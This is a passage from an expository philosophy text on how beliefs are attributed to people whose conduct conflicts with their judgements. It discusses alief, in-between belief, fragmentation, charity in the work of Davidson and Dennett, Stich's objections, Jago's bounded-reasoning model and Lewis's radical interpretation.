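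The best evidence for a state of this kind comes from a 1990 experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues. Subjects watched the experimenter pour sugar from a shop-bought container into two empty bottles, then chose which label to put on each. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a skull and crossbones also preceded by "not". The experimenter then sweetened a cup of Kool-Aid with sugar from each bottle. Subjects showed considerable reluctance to drink from the cup with the "not cyanide" sugar. They can hardly have believed that it contained cyanide, since they had seen the sugar go in and even the label denied it. An association between the word "cyanide" and danger would explain their reluctance, because it can operate even when the word follows "not".

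The experiment makes it plausible that something other than belief can affect what people do, but not that the same thing affects what Juliet does. Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims.

Schwitzgebel disputes the premise that judgements differ from habits in responding to evidence. When someone learns that "LOL" stands for "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", her spontaneous reactions to it change too, sometimes at once. Considered judgements can be slow to change. Schwitzgebel suspects that many liberals would be very slow to change their minds about racial equality if good evidence against it began to appear, because the judgement is tied to their politics. He also cites a 2009 study by Ashby Plant and colleagues,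 who reported that implicit prejudice against black people fell dramatically with extended exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. The study fits his view that such reactions respond to evidence, but it also fits Gendler's view that aliefs change through new associations, since the campaign would have given people those too.

### Belief as conduct

In Tumulty's version of the story, a new student from a racial minority asks an older one whether Juliet is one of those professors who think the white students are smarter. An answer based on Juliet's speeches would not help the new student much. David Hunter holds that people believe something when they tend to act and respond to events in ways that would serve their plans if it were true. Much of what Juliet does would make sense if black people were less intelligent. So on Hunter's approach she believes they are, and when she says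 otherwise she expresses a judgement she doesn't believe. Hunter calls such beliefs "alienated" and compares them to the desire of a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't.

In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne also favours conduct over speech, arguing that cases where the two conflict show that belief can't by its nature be tied to both. In *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2021), Schwitzgebel gives a practical reason for attending to conduct, which is that we care what people believe largely because we care how they will act. If parents could believe that their children's happiness matters more than their grades just by sincerely saying so, they could congratulate themselves on the belief while nagging about homework every evening.

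Schwitzgebel nevertheless rejects Hunter's verdict on Juliet. Nobody says "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but I judge that belief to be false." Arguing and reacting with shock to a racist remark, as Juliet does, are also behaviour, so she meets Hunter's own definition only in part. The verdict is even less convincing for Ben. He is embarrassed when he finds the bridge closed, but he would be puzzled if he had believed it was open.

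Darrell Rowbottom proposes that people's degrees of belief change with their circumstances. On this view, Ben is confident that the bridge is closed when he reads the email and loses that confidence at the wheel. Juliet believes in equality during a debate and stops believing in it when she faces a class. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither the debate nor the class. She could also give a black student's essay defending racial equality too low a mark while agreeing with its conclusion, which would require her to have both degrees of belief at once. Rowbottom has since defended the view in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, which describes two mechanisms that could produce the changes. The view suits Ben better than Juliet, because he forgets and remembers at different times.

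### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel's own verdict is that it is not quite right to say that Juliet believes in racial equality, and not quite right to say that she doesn't. His argument has three premises:

- To believe something is to have a whole cluster of dispositions. In an example from Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so if asked, skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters.
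- A person can have some of these dispositions and lack others without a good excuse. Failing to see the other skaters is an excuse for not warning them, but if every failure had an excuse, we could attribute any belief to anyone.
- There is no sharp line between having enough of the dispositions and having too few.

So some people are in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel compares them to a computer that is reliable except after a print job. It is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not for a friend who wants to print a dissertation. The most careful way to describe it is just to say when it crashes. He thinks the argument also holds under other leading theories of belief. Daniel Dennett, for instance, ties belief to patterns in behaviour and emphasises that people may fit a pattern only partly.

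Being in between believing and not believing a claim is different from having a middling credence in it. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that the bridge is closed has a definite attitude. Tumulty describes a normally cautious and frugal person who stakes her life savings on a scheme that will succeed only if a certain claim is true, yet says she has little confidence in the claim. Ramsey's method would infer a high credence from her bet, while Manski's questions would elicit a low one. On Schwitzgebel's view, neither number has to be her real credence.

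Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that the visitor on the walkway believes the floor will support her, because her trembling is a narrow and arguably excusable exception. He therefore does not treat the walkway as an in-between case. Juliet deviates much more widely, and her deviations include judgements, such as that one applicant seems less capable than another.

The case of Ben, the forgetful driver, is harder for Schwitzgebel. Ben's wife could say "You know the bridge is closed", and most epistemologists hold that people believe whatever they know. Schwitzgebel replies that knowledge is a capacity and belief a tendency, so Ben can know that the bridge is closed without fully believing it. This reply requires him to reject a widely held principle, which is a lot to give up for a verdict about one case.

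### A lapse or a missing belief

Tumulty explains why the same conduct can count either as a lapse or as evidence that the belief is missing. Someone who generally goes to the circus may miss a performance because she is ill, and she is still disposed to go. But if she stays at home because of a persistent delusion that ringmasters are assassins with orders to kill her, this suggests that she is not disposed to go to circuses at all. An observer who knows only that she was absent can't tell which explanation is right, and even someone who knows why she stayed at home may not know whether the reason is more like the illness or the delusion.

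Frances's silence on 13 April raises the same question. Tumulty argues that she is in between believing and not believing that Harry's birthday is on that date. If she doesn't believe it, then either she believes it is on some other date, which would mean she had made a mistake rather than forgotten, or she has no belief about it, like a new colleague of Harry's who has never wondered. But the colleague would have to learn the date from Harry or a personnel file, while a display of cakes in a bakery window could remind Frances. If she does believe it, Tumulty thinks something must explain why she failed to act. A thought like "It isn't Harry's birthday today" would again mean she had a false belief. A thought like "Harry isn't important" would mean she had a motive for forgetting, but people sometimes simply forget.

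Someone who thinks Frances has the belief could reply that it didn't come to mind. Tumulty answers that this doesn't explain why her silence shouldn't count as evidence against the belief. This is the weakest step in the argument, because her workload seems to explain that quite well. It accounts for the date not coming to mind, and it excuses her much as illness excuses the person who misses the circus, without requiring any further thought about Harry. The forgetful walker in the umbrella example could likewise have a standing belief in rain that didn't come to mind.

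Tumulty's general point, that people can fail at one thing without succeeding at another, is more persuasive. Someone who can't carry the tune of "Tea for Two" need not be singing a different song, and Juliet may fall short of believing in equality without having a second, racist belief. But Juliet's errors all favour white students. Stress might make her mark carelessly, but it would not by itself produce that bias. Something about race must be influencing her, whether or not we call it a belief.

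### Beliefs in fragments

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) imagines how Lewis would have behaved. Asked which way was north while walking along the street, he would have pointed at right angles to it. On the train, he would have pointed along the track. In either place, he would have said that the street and the railway were parallel, and he would have set off at right angles to the one he was on to reach the other.

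Egan also describes a friend who was watching a film at home when a thunderstorm cut off the power. The friend decided to check email instead and went upstairs to switch on the computer. When nothing happened, the friend saw the mistake at once. Egan argues as follows:

- Going upstairs was a deliberate act, and to explain it we need a belief that the computer would probably work.
- The friend's embarrassment, and readiness to say "Yeah, duh" when asked whether computers need electricity, call for beliefs that imply it wouldn't.
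- No single credence function represents both states of mind.
- It would be a mistake to treat either piece of behaviour as having nothing to do with belief.

So we should represent the friend's beliefs as fragments that guide different activities. The friend had the information about electricity all along but didn't use it when deciding to go upstairs. Different fragments can guide different activities at the same time, so this approach can also allow Juliet to agree with an essay while undervaluing it.

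Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the idea a more exact form. Their character Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she is the person in 23-H. Asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans and can't produce it. Elga and Rayo describe him with an "access table", which lists the situations he may face and the information available to him in each:

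| Situation | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| He hears a name and has to give the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| He hears an apartment number and has to give the name | Nothing relevant |

They prefer a version in which each row contains a credence function, and the agent should maximise expected utility using the function for her situation. This makes it harder to measure belief by betting. Jack might bet heavily that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, but refuse to bet on any name if he had to supply it himself. If a passenger offered Ben odds on the bridge being closed, the offer would remind him of the email, so his response could not measure the credence he had been acting on while driving.

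The main objection is that an access table with enough rows could fit any behaviour. If "driving to work on the second morning of the closure" counts as a separate situation, the table just lists what Ben does and explains nothing. Elga and Rayo reply that the situations should be narrow enough to cover as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, and broad enough to keep the description systematic. This is sensible, but it leaves the observer a lot of discretion. If the observer gives "leaving the house in a hurry" its own row, the forgetful walker may have acted reasonably on the information available to her at the door, whereas without that row she made a mistake.

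Fragmentation explains Ben's and Frances's behaviour well, because a reminder makes the missing information available. It does little to explain why the visitor on the Skywalk trembles even while thinking about how strong the glass is.

### Acting against one's better judgement

Reminding a smoker that she ought to stop does little if she already knows it. She may also have no false beliefs about what cigarettes do to her. If we assume that she maximises expected utility, and count her craving towards utility, we can explain her smoking by saying that she wants the cigarette more than she wants to avoid the harm. But this explanation leaves out her belief that she is doing the wrong thing. R. M. Hare would have denied that she really believes this if she was able to refrain.

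Chislenko (2016), in *Intention and Normative Belief*, argues that someone who smokes against her own judgement believes both that she ought not to smoke and that she ought to. On this account, an intention to do something is a belief that one ought to do it, so in intending to light the cigarette she believes that she ought to. Her belief that she ought not to is often held with more conviction or after more thought. It is hard to accept that she believes she ought to smoke if she sincerely denies it, and the reason for attributing this belief to her comes mostly from a theory of what intentions are. Chislenko accepts that people must then be somewhat wrong about their own beliefs, but considers the amount of error small and plausible.

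If someone says she ought to stop doing something but rarely manages to, Schwitzgebel would look at the rest of her life to judge whether she believes it. If she feels guilty, makes serious plans to avoid temptation and asks her friends to help, she can believe that she ought to stop. If she only says so, she doesn't really have the belief. He therefore thinks that some cases of weakness of will are cases of in-between belief, but doubts that all are.

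### What further behaviour could show

An observer who can't tell whether a person lapsed or lacks the belief can often find out more by waiting, reminding the person or changing what is at stake.

| Person | What a reminder does | What would suggest that the belief is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | He changes route, and may forget again tomorrow | He finds the bridge closed and asks why nobody told him |
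| Frances | She exclaims that she forgot | She says the birthday is in August |
| The Skywalk visitor | Nothing, as she already has the belief in mind | She will not step onto the glass at any price |
| Juliet | She may correct one mark, but the bias returns | She recommends white supremacist literature to her friends |
| The smoker | Very little | She feels no guilt and makes no plans to stop |

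Raising the stakes can help separate belief from superstition. The philosopher H. H. Price described people who will step into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but who walk under it without a qualm when they are late for a train. He called their attitude "half-belief" because they throw it off when circumstances change. Gendler points out that fear of heights, by contrast, persists. If her child were in danger on the far side of a glass bridge, she would cross it with her eyes open, but she would still shudder.

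A mother who crosses a bridge to rescue her child gives weaker evidence that she believes it is safe than a visitor who walks onto the glass Skywalk over the Grand Canyon for fun. The mother might cross even if she thought the bridge quite likely to break. But if dying is a million times as bad for the visitor as the thrill is good, and she maximises expected utility, she will step onto the glass only if her credence that it will break is below about one in a million.

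Seeing what changes a reaction would also help. If Juliet's surprise faded as soon as someone showed her a good argument, it would look more like a product of belief. If it faded only after years of teaching excellent black students, an alief would be a better explanation, though not the only one, because those years would also give her more evidence.

Other disagreements would remain however much we observed. Even if Zimmerman, Hunter and Schwitzgebel agreed on everything Juliet would do, say and feel in any circumstances, they could still disagree about what she believes, because they differ on which of these facts matter. Schwitzgebel thinks there are only better and worse ways of conceptualising the world, given our values and the empirical facts, and he openly favours a concept of belief that makes it harder for people to think well of themselves.

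Everyday talk about belief doesn't settle the matter either, because people adapt it to their purposes. The older student can tell the younger one that Juliet thinks white students are smarter, and someone arranging a debate can say that she believes in racial equality, and neither would mislead anyone. Tumulty adds that we sometimes attribute attitudes to people in order to change them. A friend who tells the smoker "You really want to quit" may be encouraging her more than describing her.

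It can also be hard to tell whether a case really cannot be settled. If Harry had badly offended Frances a few days before his birthday, her silence would no longer be puzzling. Tumulty also describes Colin, who says he is glad to share the housework equally but avoids the laundry and the dishes. Cleaning products bring on his asthma, which seems to explain the avoidance, but he happily washes the car with a powerful detergent. To prove that a case cannot be settled, one would have to show that no hidden attitude or recent change of mind explains it, and Tumulty concedes that nobody can prove that conclusively.

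## Assuming rationality in order to interpret: Davidson and Dennett

Friends puzzled by Frances's silence on Harry's birthday already know a lot about her. They speak her language and most of what she does makes sense to them, so they can treat one odd day as an exception. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand someone without knowing at first what she believes or what her words mean. He and Daniel Dennett both answered that the interpreter has to start by assuming that she is largely rational, an assumption philosophers call charity. If they are right, there is a limit to how irrational anyone could be.

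### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson adapted his problem from Quine's work on translation and called it radical interpretation. An interpreter arrives among people whose language he does not know at all. He can watch them and listen to them, and Davidson allows him one piece of psychology. He can tell when a speaker holds a sentence true, even before he knows what the sentence means. The procedure, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, goes roughly like this:

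1. The interpreter notices that a woman holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near her.
2. He assumes that she is right about the weather, so that on those occasions she believes it is raining.
3. He infers that "Es regnet" is true in her language if and only if it is raining.
4. He checks this on other occasions, and against other sentences that contain the same words. He is aiming for a finite set of rules that gives the conditions under which each of her sentences is true.
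5. If a sentence still doesn't fit, he revises his account of her words or concludes that she has a false belief.

Davidson's second step is to apply charity by provisionally fixing what the woman believes. People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. The interpreter could infer either the meaning or the belief from the other, but at first he knows neither. Ramsey met the same difficulty with credences and utilities, and began by fixing one credence.

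Once the interpreter understands a speaker's words, he can use them to discover beliefs that he did not assume, including false ones. If she hears a hose on the roof and says "Es regnet" ("it is raining"), it makes more sense to suppose that she is mistaken than that the words also mean "someone is hosing the roof". Davidson's aim is to make her intelligible, even if that sometimes means attributing false beliefs to her.

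Sometimes an interpreter can choose whether to attribute an unusual meaning or a false belief to a speaker. If she calls emeralds "blue", the interpreter can say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and has a false belief about them. Davidson thought either interpretation would do if it were used consistently, just as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Whether she has a false belief about emeralds would then depend partly on how the interpreter chooses to translate her.

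Davidson had another reason for thinking that a speaker must be mostly right and mostly consistent, which is that what a belief is about depends partly on the speaker's other beliefs. If the woman seems to believe that it is raining, but also that rain is dry, rises from the ground and falls only indoors, then each added belief gives the interpreter less reason to think that her belief is about rain. If she seemed to be wrong about nearly everything, that would be better evidence that he had misunderstood her than that she really was wrong.

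Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, cite a reply by the philosopher Colin McGinn. He argued that we can start interpreting a person by seeing which objects she is interacting with, without assuming that most of her beliefs are true. Knowing that she is looking at a tree helps, but the interpreter still needs some assumption about how well she sees, because she might take the tree for a telegraph pole.

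### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's method, unlike Davidson's, can be applied to agents without language, such as mice. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduces it with three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the events inside the machine using the laws of physics. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes that nothing breaks down. Neither is practical when playing against a good program, so an opponent does better to predict the move that would be best given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the computer has. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

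Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, quotes Dennett's later instructions, which have four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. It ought to believe that the cat is at the first hole and the cheese is at the second, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive, so we predict that it will go for the cheese.

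Suppose the woman's neighbour knows that the morning forecast was for heavy rain. He reasons that she ought to expect rain and want to stay dry, so he predicts that she will take her umbrella, but she leaves without it. Dennett says that when such a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what information the person has or how much she cares about her goals, and only later question her rationality. The neighbour will therefore first suspect that she missed the forecast or doesn't mind getting wet, and will consider that she forgot only when those explanations have failed. This order is reasonable if people seldom forget, but it can mislead him about someone like the forgetful walker.

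Davidson and Dennett are both interpretivists, who think that having a belief consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. They disagree about what makes an interpretation correct. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) describes a Catholic parishioner who says in Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", yet attends Mass every Sunday and recites the creed. Her deacon thinks she does not believe in the resurrection, and her priest thinks she does. On Curry's reading, Davidson would favour whichever interpretation made her more intelligible as a rational agent. Dennett would favour whichever better predicted what she will do, and he allows that the two could tie.

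### The argument for a rational background

Neither philosopher denies that people make mistakes. They hold that we can attribute mistakes only to someone who is rational most of the time, and their reasons amount to the following argument:

1. We cannot observe beliefs and desires directly, so we attribute them in order to explain and predict what people say and do.
2. A list of beliefs and desires predicts nothing unless we also assume something about how the person gets from them to further beliefs and to acts.
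3. The assumption we need is that she mostly believes what follows from her beliefs and does what would serve her desires.
4. To call a belief or an act irrational is to say that it conflicts with her evidence or with other attitudes of hers, and we must have attributed those attitudes already.
5. Therefore we can find her irrational on one point only if we have found her rational on most others.

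An example supports the second premise. If a man is standing under a tree in a downpour, we would normally say that he wants to stay dry and believes the tree will shelter him. But he might instead want to get wet, know that stepping out would get him wet, and irrationally stay put. If people might do anything, whatever they believed and wanted, this explanation would be as good as the first. Dennett adds that we could then never rule out the prediction that an agent will "do something utterly stupid", and so could not predict anything.

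The forgetful walker illustrates the fourth premise. We can say she made a mistake in leaving her umbrella behind only because we think she expected rain and hated getting wet. Our evidence for that is the sensible things she does, such as closing the windows and answering "yes" when asked whether it will rain. If she were as careless about everything as she was about the umbrella, we would have no reason to think she expected rain.

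The third premise is the most doubtful, because we can also make predictions from a regular error. A child who never carries when adding will say that 27 and 15 make 32. A teacher who knows this can predict her answer, but one who assumes that she adds correctly will predict 42. The first teacher still has to assume that the child can add 7 and 5, understands the question, and wants to answer it. So the example supports the conclusion that we need some regular connection between attitudes and acts, and that in practice a good part of it will be rational. This is a weaker conclusion than Davidson's and Dennett's.

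Dennett also argued that natural selection would have given creatures appropriate beliefs. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless. Similarly, a rule of thumb can be an invalid way to reason and still usually give the right answer in the animal's environment.

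### The boy who gives the wrong change

Stich's main objection is that we attribute irrational beliefs all the time and without difficulty. If an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, it can't get a sum wrong. But when a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich 2 cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

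It is harder to say exactly what the boy believes. Suppose the lemonade costs 10 cents and Stich pays with a 25-cent coin. The boy owes him 15 cents but hands over 13.

| Belief we might attribute to the boy | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A quarter is worth 23 cents | He gives 2 cents too little whenever someone pays with a quarter |
| The lemonade costs 12 cents | He asks the next customer for 12 cents |
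| 25 − 10 = 13 | He writes the same answer on paper |
| The coins in his hand come to 15 cents | He counts them aloud and gets 15 |
| He has given the right change | He is surprised when Stich complains |

If the boy is surprised, he presumably believed that he had given the right change, but any of the other four beliefs could have led him to that one. Suppose Stich then questions him. The boy says that a quarter is worth 25 cents, that lemonade costs 10 and that the difference is 15, and he correctly counts the coins as 13 cents. His answers count against each of those four beliefs, yet he had just handed over the money as if nothing were wrong.

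Dennett's reply, as Jago summarises it, is that we should not expect beliefs and desires to explain a genuine slip. The boy made an irrational mistake, so we should not look for his rational reasons. Stich's review of Dennett's later book *The Intentional Stance* helps explain why there may be no exact answer about what the boy believed. According to Stich, Dennett thinks the idea that a person's belief has a single, precise content is a philosopher's myth. For Dennett, we attribute beliefs to make sense of a pattern in behaviour, and at the moment of the slip the boy's behaviour fits neither the pattern of someone who can subtract nor that of someone with a definite false belief about subtraction.

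This is more persuasive about the boy's calculation than about the belief it produced. We need his belief that he has given the right change to explain why he calmly turns to the next customer. Similarly, Stich imagines an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin because he miscalculated by hand where to set the controls. There may be no reason for his mistake, but it left him with a false belief about the setting, and he acted rationally on that belief. Stich also sees nothing incoherent in saying that a man has miscalculated his bank balance.

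### How much evidence of error is enough?

Thagard and Nisbett, a philosopher and a psychologist, distinguish five strengths of charity:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give any special prior favour to the view that they are irrational.
3. Do not judge them irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they go wrong.
4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
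5. Never judge them irrational.

They defend the third. They think Davidson went much too far when he wrote that to understand others "we must count them right in most matters", and their case rests largely on experiments. In one, Kahneman and Tversky asked people about two hospitals, one with about 15 births a day and one with about 45. People thought the smaller hospital was no more likely to have days with an unusual proportion of boys. In fact, if boys and girls are equally likely, boys will make up more than 60 percent of births on about 15 percent of days at the smaller hospital and about 7 percent of days at the larger. In another, reading about a particularly squalid case of someone living on welfare worsened people's opinion of welfare recipients just as much when they were told the case was highly atypical.

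A charitable enough observer could explain such answers away by supposing that the subjects misread the question or weren't trying. Thagard and Nisbett object that if we always do this, we will never discover how people actually reason, and we can't teach them to reason better. They suggest instead that people untrained in statistics use simpler rules that work for many problems and fail for others. This account can be tested, and it predicts which questions people will get wrong.

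Thagard and Nisbett concede that the case for charity is stronger when we interpret choices, because some background belief or desire could nearly always justify an odd choice. Critics of betting experiments have said that people who bet badly are maximising amusement or self-esteem rather than money. Thagard and Nisbett accept that this may be true, but they want independent evidence. By their standard, the neighbour needs more than a failed prediction to conclude that the woman forgot her umbrella. He also needs some account of the lapse, for example that she was late and talking on the phone as she left.

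These experiments don't refute the argument for a rational background. To conclude that people reason badly about births, the researchers had to assume that their subjects understood English, knew what a hospital was and were trying to answer correctly. The experiments do show that a person can be rational enough for others to interpret and still make predictable mistakes.

### Minimal rationality and missing information

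In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that a believer need only be minimally rational. She must draw some of the inferences that follow from her beliefs, remove some of the inconsistencies and do some of the things that would serve her desires, but not all of them, because nobody has the time or memory for that. For example, a full table of the ways in which 100 unrelated sentences could be true or false has about 10³⁰ rows, and a computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish. No known method of testing beliefs for consistency is quick in every case.

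Cherniak's condition fits real people far better than the ideal does, but an observer can infer less from it. If the woman believes that it is raining and that rain will ruin her hat, we can't conclude that she believes her hat is in danger, because she may have missed that inference. Dennett had already considered weakening the ideal in this way and doubted there was any principled place to stop. He compared doing so to adding a rule to chess that a game is still legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves.

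In *Can we interpret irrational behavior?* (2004), Lisa Bortolotti argues that interpretation fails when the interpreter lacks relevant information about the agent or its surroundings, whether or not the agent is behaving rationally. A grandmaster who gives away a queen for good reasons may baffle a beginner, but the people in Price's example who avoid walking under ladders are easy to understand even though they are irrational. Bortolotti therefore recommends giving up the idea that we can attribute beliefs only to rational agents.

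One of Stich's cases is a problem for this view. Otto's job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. It flashes, and he does nothing. He says that he had memorised the instructions, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. It seems that hearing more from him would not solve the problem. A neurologist might explain what happened, but perhaps not in terms of what Otto believed and wanted.

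### Imagining oneself in the other person's position

Stich contrasts Otto with Oscar, a safety engineer who failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied danger, but nobody could have seen this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Both men missed a consequence of what they knew. We understand Oscar at once because we would have missed the danger too, but we can't imagine missing what Otto missed.

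In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed the name "principle of humanity" for the rule that we should attribute to people the attitudes we suppose we would have in their circumstances. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water from it and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, out of sight. We should take Paul to be talking about the man he can see, and so attribute a false belief to him, because in his place we would have been talking about that man. Taking him to mean the man in the garden would make his statement true, but Paul has no idea that man exists.

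Stich similarly holds that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal of rationality. This explains why the lemonade seller's mistake doesn't puzzle us. It also avoids the question of what someone ought to believe, which Stich finds obscure. He asks, for example, whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, or only that there is some food there.

The principle of humanity works less well when the observer and the agent differ in ability. Jago imagines a strong chess player whose novice opponent makes a move he would never have made. If he attributes to her what he would have thought in her position, he will conclude that she knew the move was bad. But she thought it was good, because she couldn't see as far ahead as he could. Observers who use the principle therefore have to imagine having the agent's limitations as well as her evidence, and the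 principle doesn't specify what those limitations are.

### Jago's model of limited reasoning

Jago tries to measure one such limitation. He objects that Dennett's procedure attributes far too many beliefs. It implies, for instance, that any student who knows the rules of logic and wants to do well will get nearly everything right in a logic exam. Dennett's answer was to start with perfect rationality and revise downwards, but Jago finds no satisfactory method for doing that. He instead starts with what a person has observed and adds reasoning one step at a time.

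Each state in Jago's model is a set of sentences. The first contains the agent's minimal beliefs, which come mainly from observation. The observer then chooses some rules of inference that the agent could plausibly use. Each application of a rule adds one sentence and leads to a new state, and because there is usually more than one inference to draw, the states branch out like a tree. Suppose the woman with the umbrella starts with four beliefs:

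- There are black clouds overhead.
- If there are black clouds overhead, it will rain.
- If it will rain, walking without an umbrella will soak her.
- If walking without an umbrella will soak her, it will ruin the letter in her pocket.

Suppose also that her only rule is to infer B from A and "if A then B".

| Steps of reasoning | What she can add |
|---|---|
| 1 | It will rain |
| 2 | Walking without an umbrella will soak her |
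| 3 | Walking without an umbrella will ruin the letter |

The observer now looks for the smallest number of steps, δ, that would explain her behaviour. If she takes the umbrella to avoid a soaking, two steps are enough, so δ is 2. In Jago's notation,

Bel φ = ◇^δ φ

which means that she believes φ if she could reach a state containing φ in δ steps. The model gives her the belief that she would get soaked, but not the belief that her letter is in danger. All the consequences of her beliefs, however remote, are what Jago calls her commitments, and only an ideal reasoner would believe all of those.

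She therefore believes that walking without an umbrella will soak her, and that if it soaks her it will ruin the letter, but not that it will ruin the letter. This sounds odd when only one step is missing. Jago compares it to drawing a sharp line between red and orange in a row of patches that change colour gradually. Any line is artificial, but the ends of the row are still different colours. A single value of δ is also too crude for someone who reasons at length about quantum physics and hardly at all about shoes, so Jago suggests counting only lines of reasoning that stay relevant to the behaviour being explained.

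The model deals well with consequences that nobody could expect the agent to see, such as the one Oscar missed, but less well with slips. The lemonade seller reached a wrong answer rather than stopping one step short of the right one, and Jago's formal rules cover only deductive reasoning. Measuring δ by what people do is also a problem, because it assumes that they act on the beliefs they reach. If the woman leaves her umbrella at home, the observer could lower δ to 1 and say that she never worked out that she would get soaked, or leave it at 2 and say that she worked it out and then forgot.

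## David Lewis's method: near-enough rationality and the agent's kind

If the woman worked out that she would get soaked and then forgot, her behaviour at the door doesn't reveal that she had worked it out. The American philosopher David Lewis held that she can still have such a belief, because a person's attitudes depend partly on what her inner states usually do in others of her kind. He set out this theory piecemeal over about twenty years, starting with a paper that began as a conversation with Davidson.

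### The 1974 version

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an observer who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light reaches him and the charge of every particle in him, but nothing yet about his mind. Lewis was not offering a way to find out what the neighbours think. He wanted to know which facts make it true that Karl believes what he does, and an observer with unlimited information is a vivid way of asking. He thought two principles could settle Karl's beliefs and desires:

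- Rationalisation requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea. In decision-theoretic terms, what he did should have at least as much expected utility as anything else he could have done.
- Charity requires that Karl believe and want what he ought to, given the life he has led. Some common way of learning from evidence should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from his evidence to roughly his. Some common set of basic values should likewise lie behind his desires and ours. Lewis allowed for differences in training, since Karl may never have learned to like raw eel.

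Lewis's four other principles concern Karl's language. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first and to treat his speech as just more behaviour to interpret, whereas Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker holds true.

Charity and rationalisation can conflict. Suppose the forgetful walker has heard a forecast of heavy rain. Charity favours saying that she expects rain and would hate to get wet, since most of us would in her place. Rationalisation favours saying that she doubts the forecast or doesn't mind getting wet, because otherwise she had no good reason to leave her umbrella. Lewis proposed striking the best balance between the principles. If several compromises are equally good, there is no fact about which is right, and he thought the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. But he did not say how much weight each principle should have,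 so we can't use the 1974 version to work out what the walker believed.

### What she would have done on other evidence

Both principles concern only what Karl actually did and the evidence he actually had. In Lewis's later theory, as Elliott reconstructs it, what he would have done on other evidence matters too. The later theory starts from folk psychology, the largely unspoken understanding by which people explain and predict one another. A belief is whatever inner state typically has the causes and effects that folk psychology leads us to expect of that belief. Lewis's most important principle, which he called fit, describes those causes and effects. In a simplified form it runs as follows:

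Being in a state S amounts to having credences P and utilities U only if, for any evidence e, an agent in S who received e would then do what maximises expected utility under P(· | e) and U.

The principle also links each state to later ones. If learning e takes the agent from S into another state, the new state must be one in which she has credences P(· | e) and the same utilities U. Here P(· | e) stands for her credences P after she has learned e. For example, her new credence in rain is P(rain | e) = P(rain and e) / P(e).

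Take the doubter (credence in rain 0.2, cost of getting wet 4) and the hardy walker (0.8 and 1), who both left their umbrellas at home. Suppose each thinks there is a 0.9 chance of a black cloud at breakfast if it is going to rain and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. If they had seen such a cloud, their credences in rain would have been

doubter: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

hardy walker: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.92

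The product of credence and cost would have been 1.71 for the doubter, so she would have taken her umbrella. It would have been 0.92 for the hardy walker, so she would have left hers. They differ in this way even if the sky was clear that morning. Elliott makes the same point about a man who would run from anyone with a red nose and silly shoes. He is afraid of clowns even if he never meets one.

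Evidence that the agent might have had in the past also matters. If the walker's present credences came from last night's credences together with the forecast, then interpreting her this morning commits us to an interpretation of her last night, and so to a claim about what she would be doing now if the forecast had been for sunshine.

### Why Lewis asks for so little rationality

The forgetful walker doesn't satisfy the formula, since she expected rain but didn't maximise expected utility. Lewis regarded the formula as an ideal that people only approximate, and thought everyone knows this about everyone else. *Reduction of Mind* therefore treats folk psychology as a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality". People who meet its standards are more rational than not, but still make mistakes.

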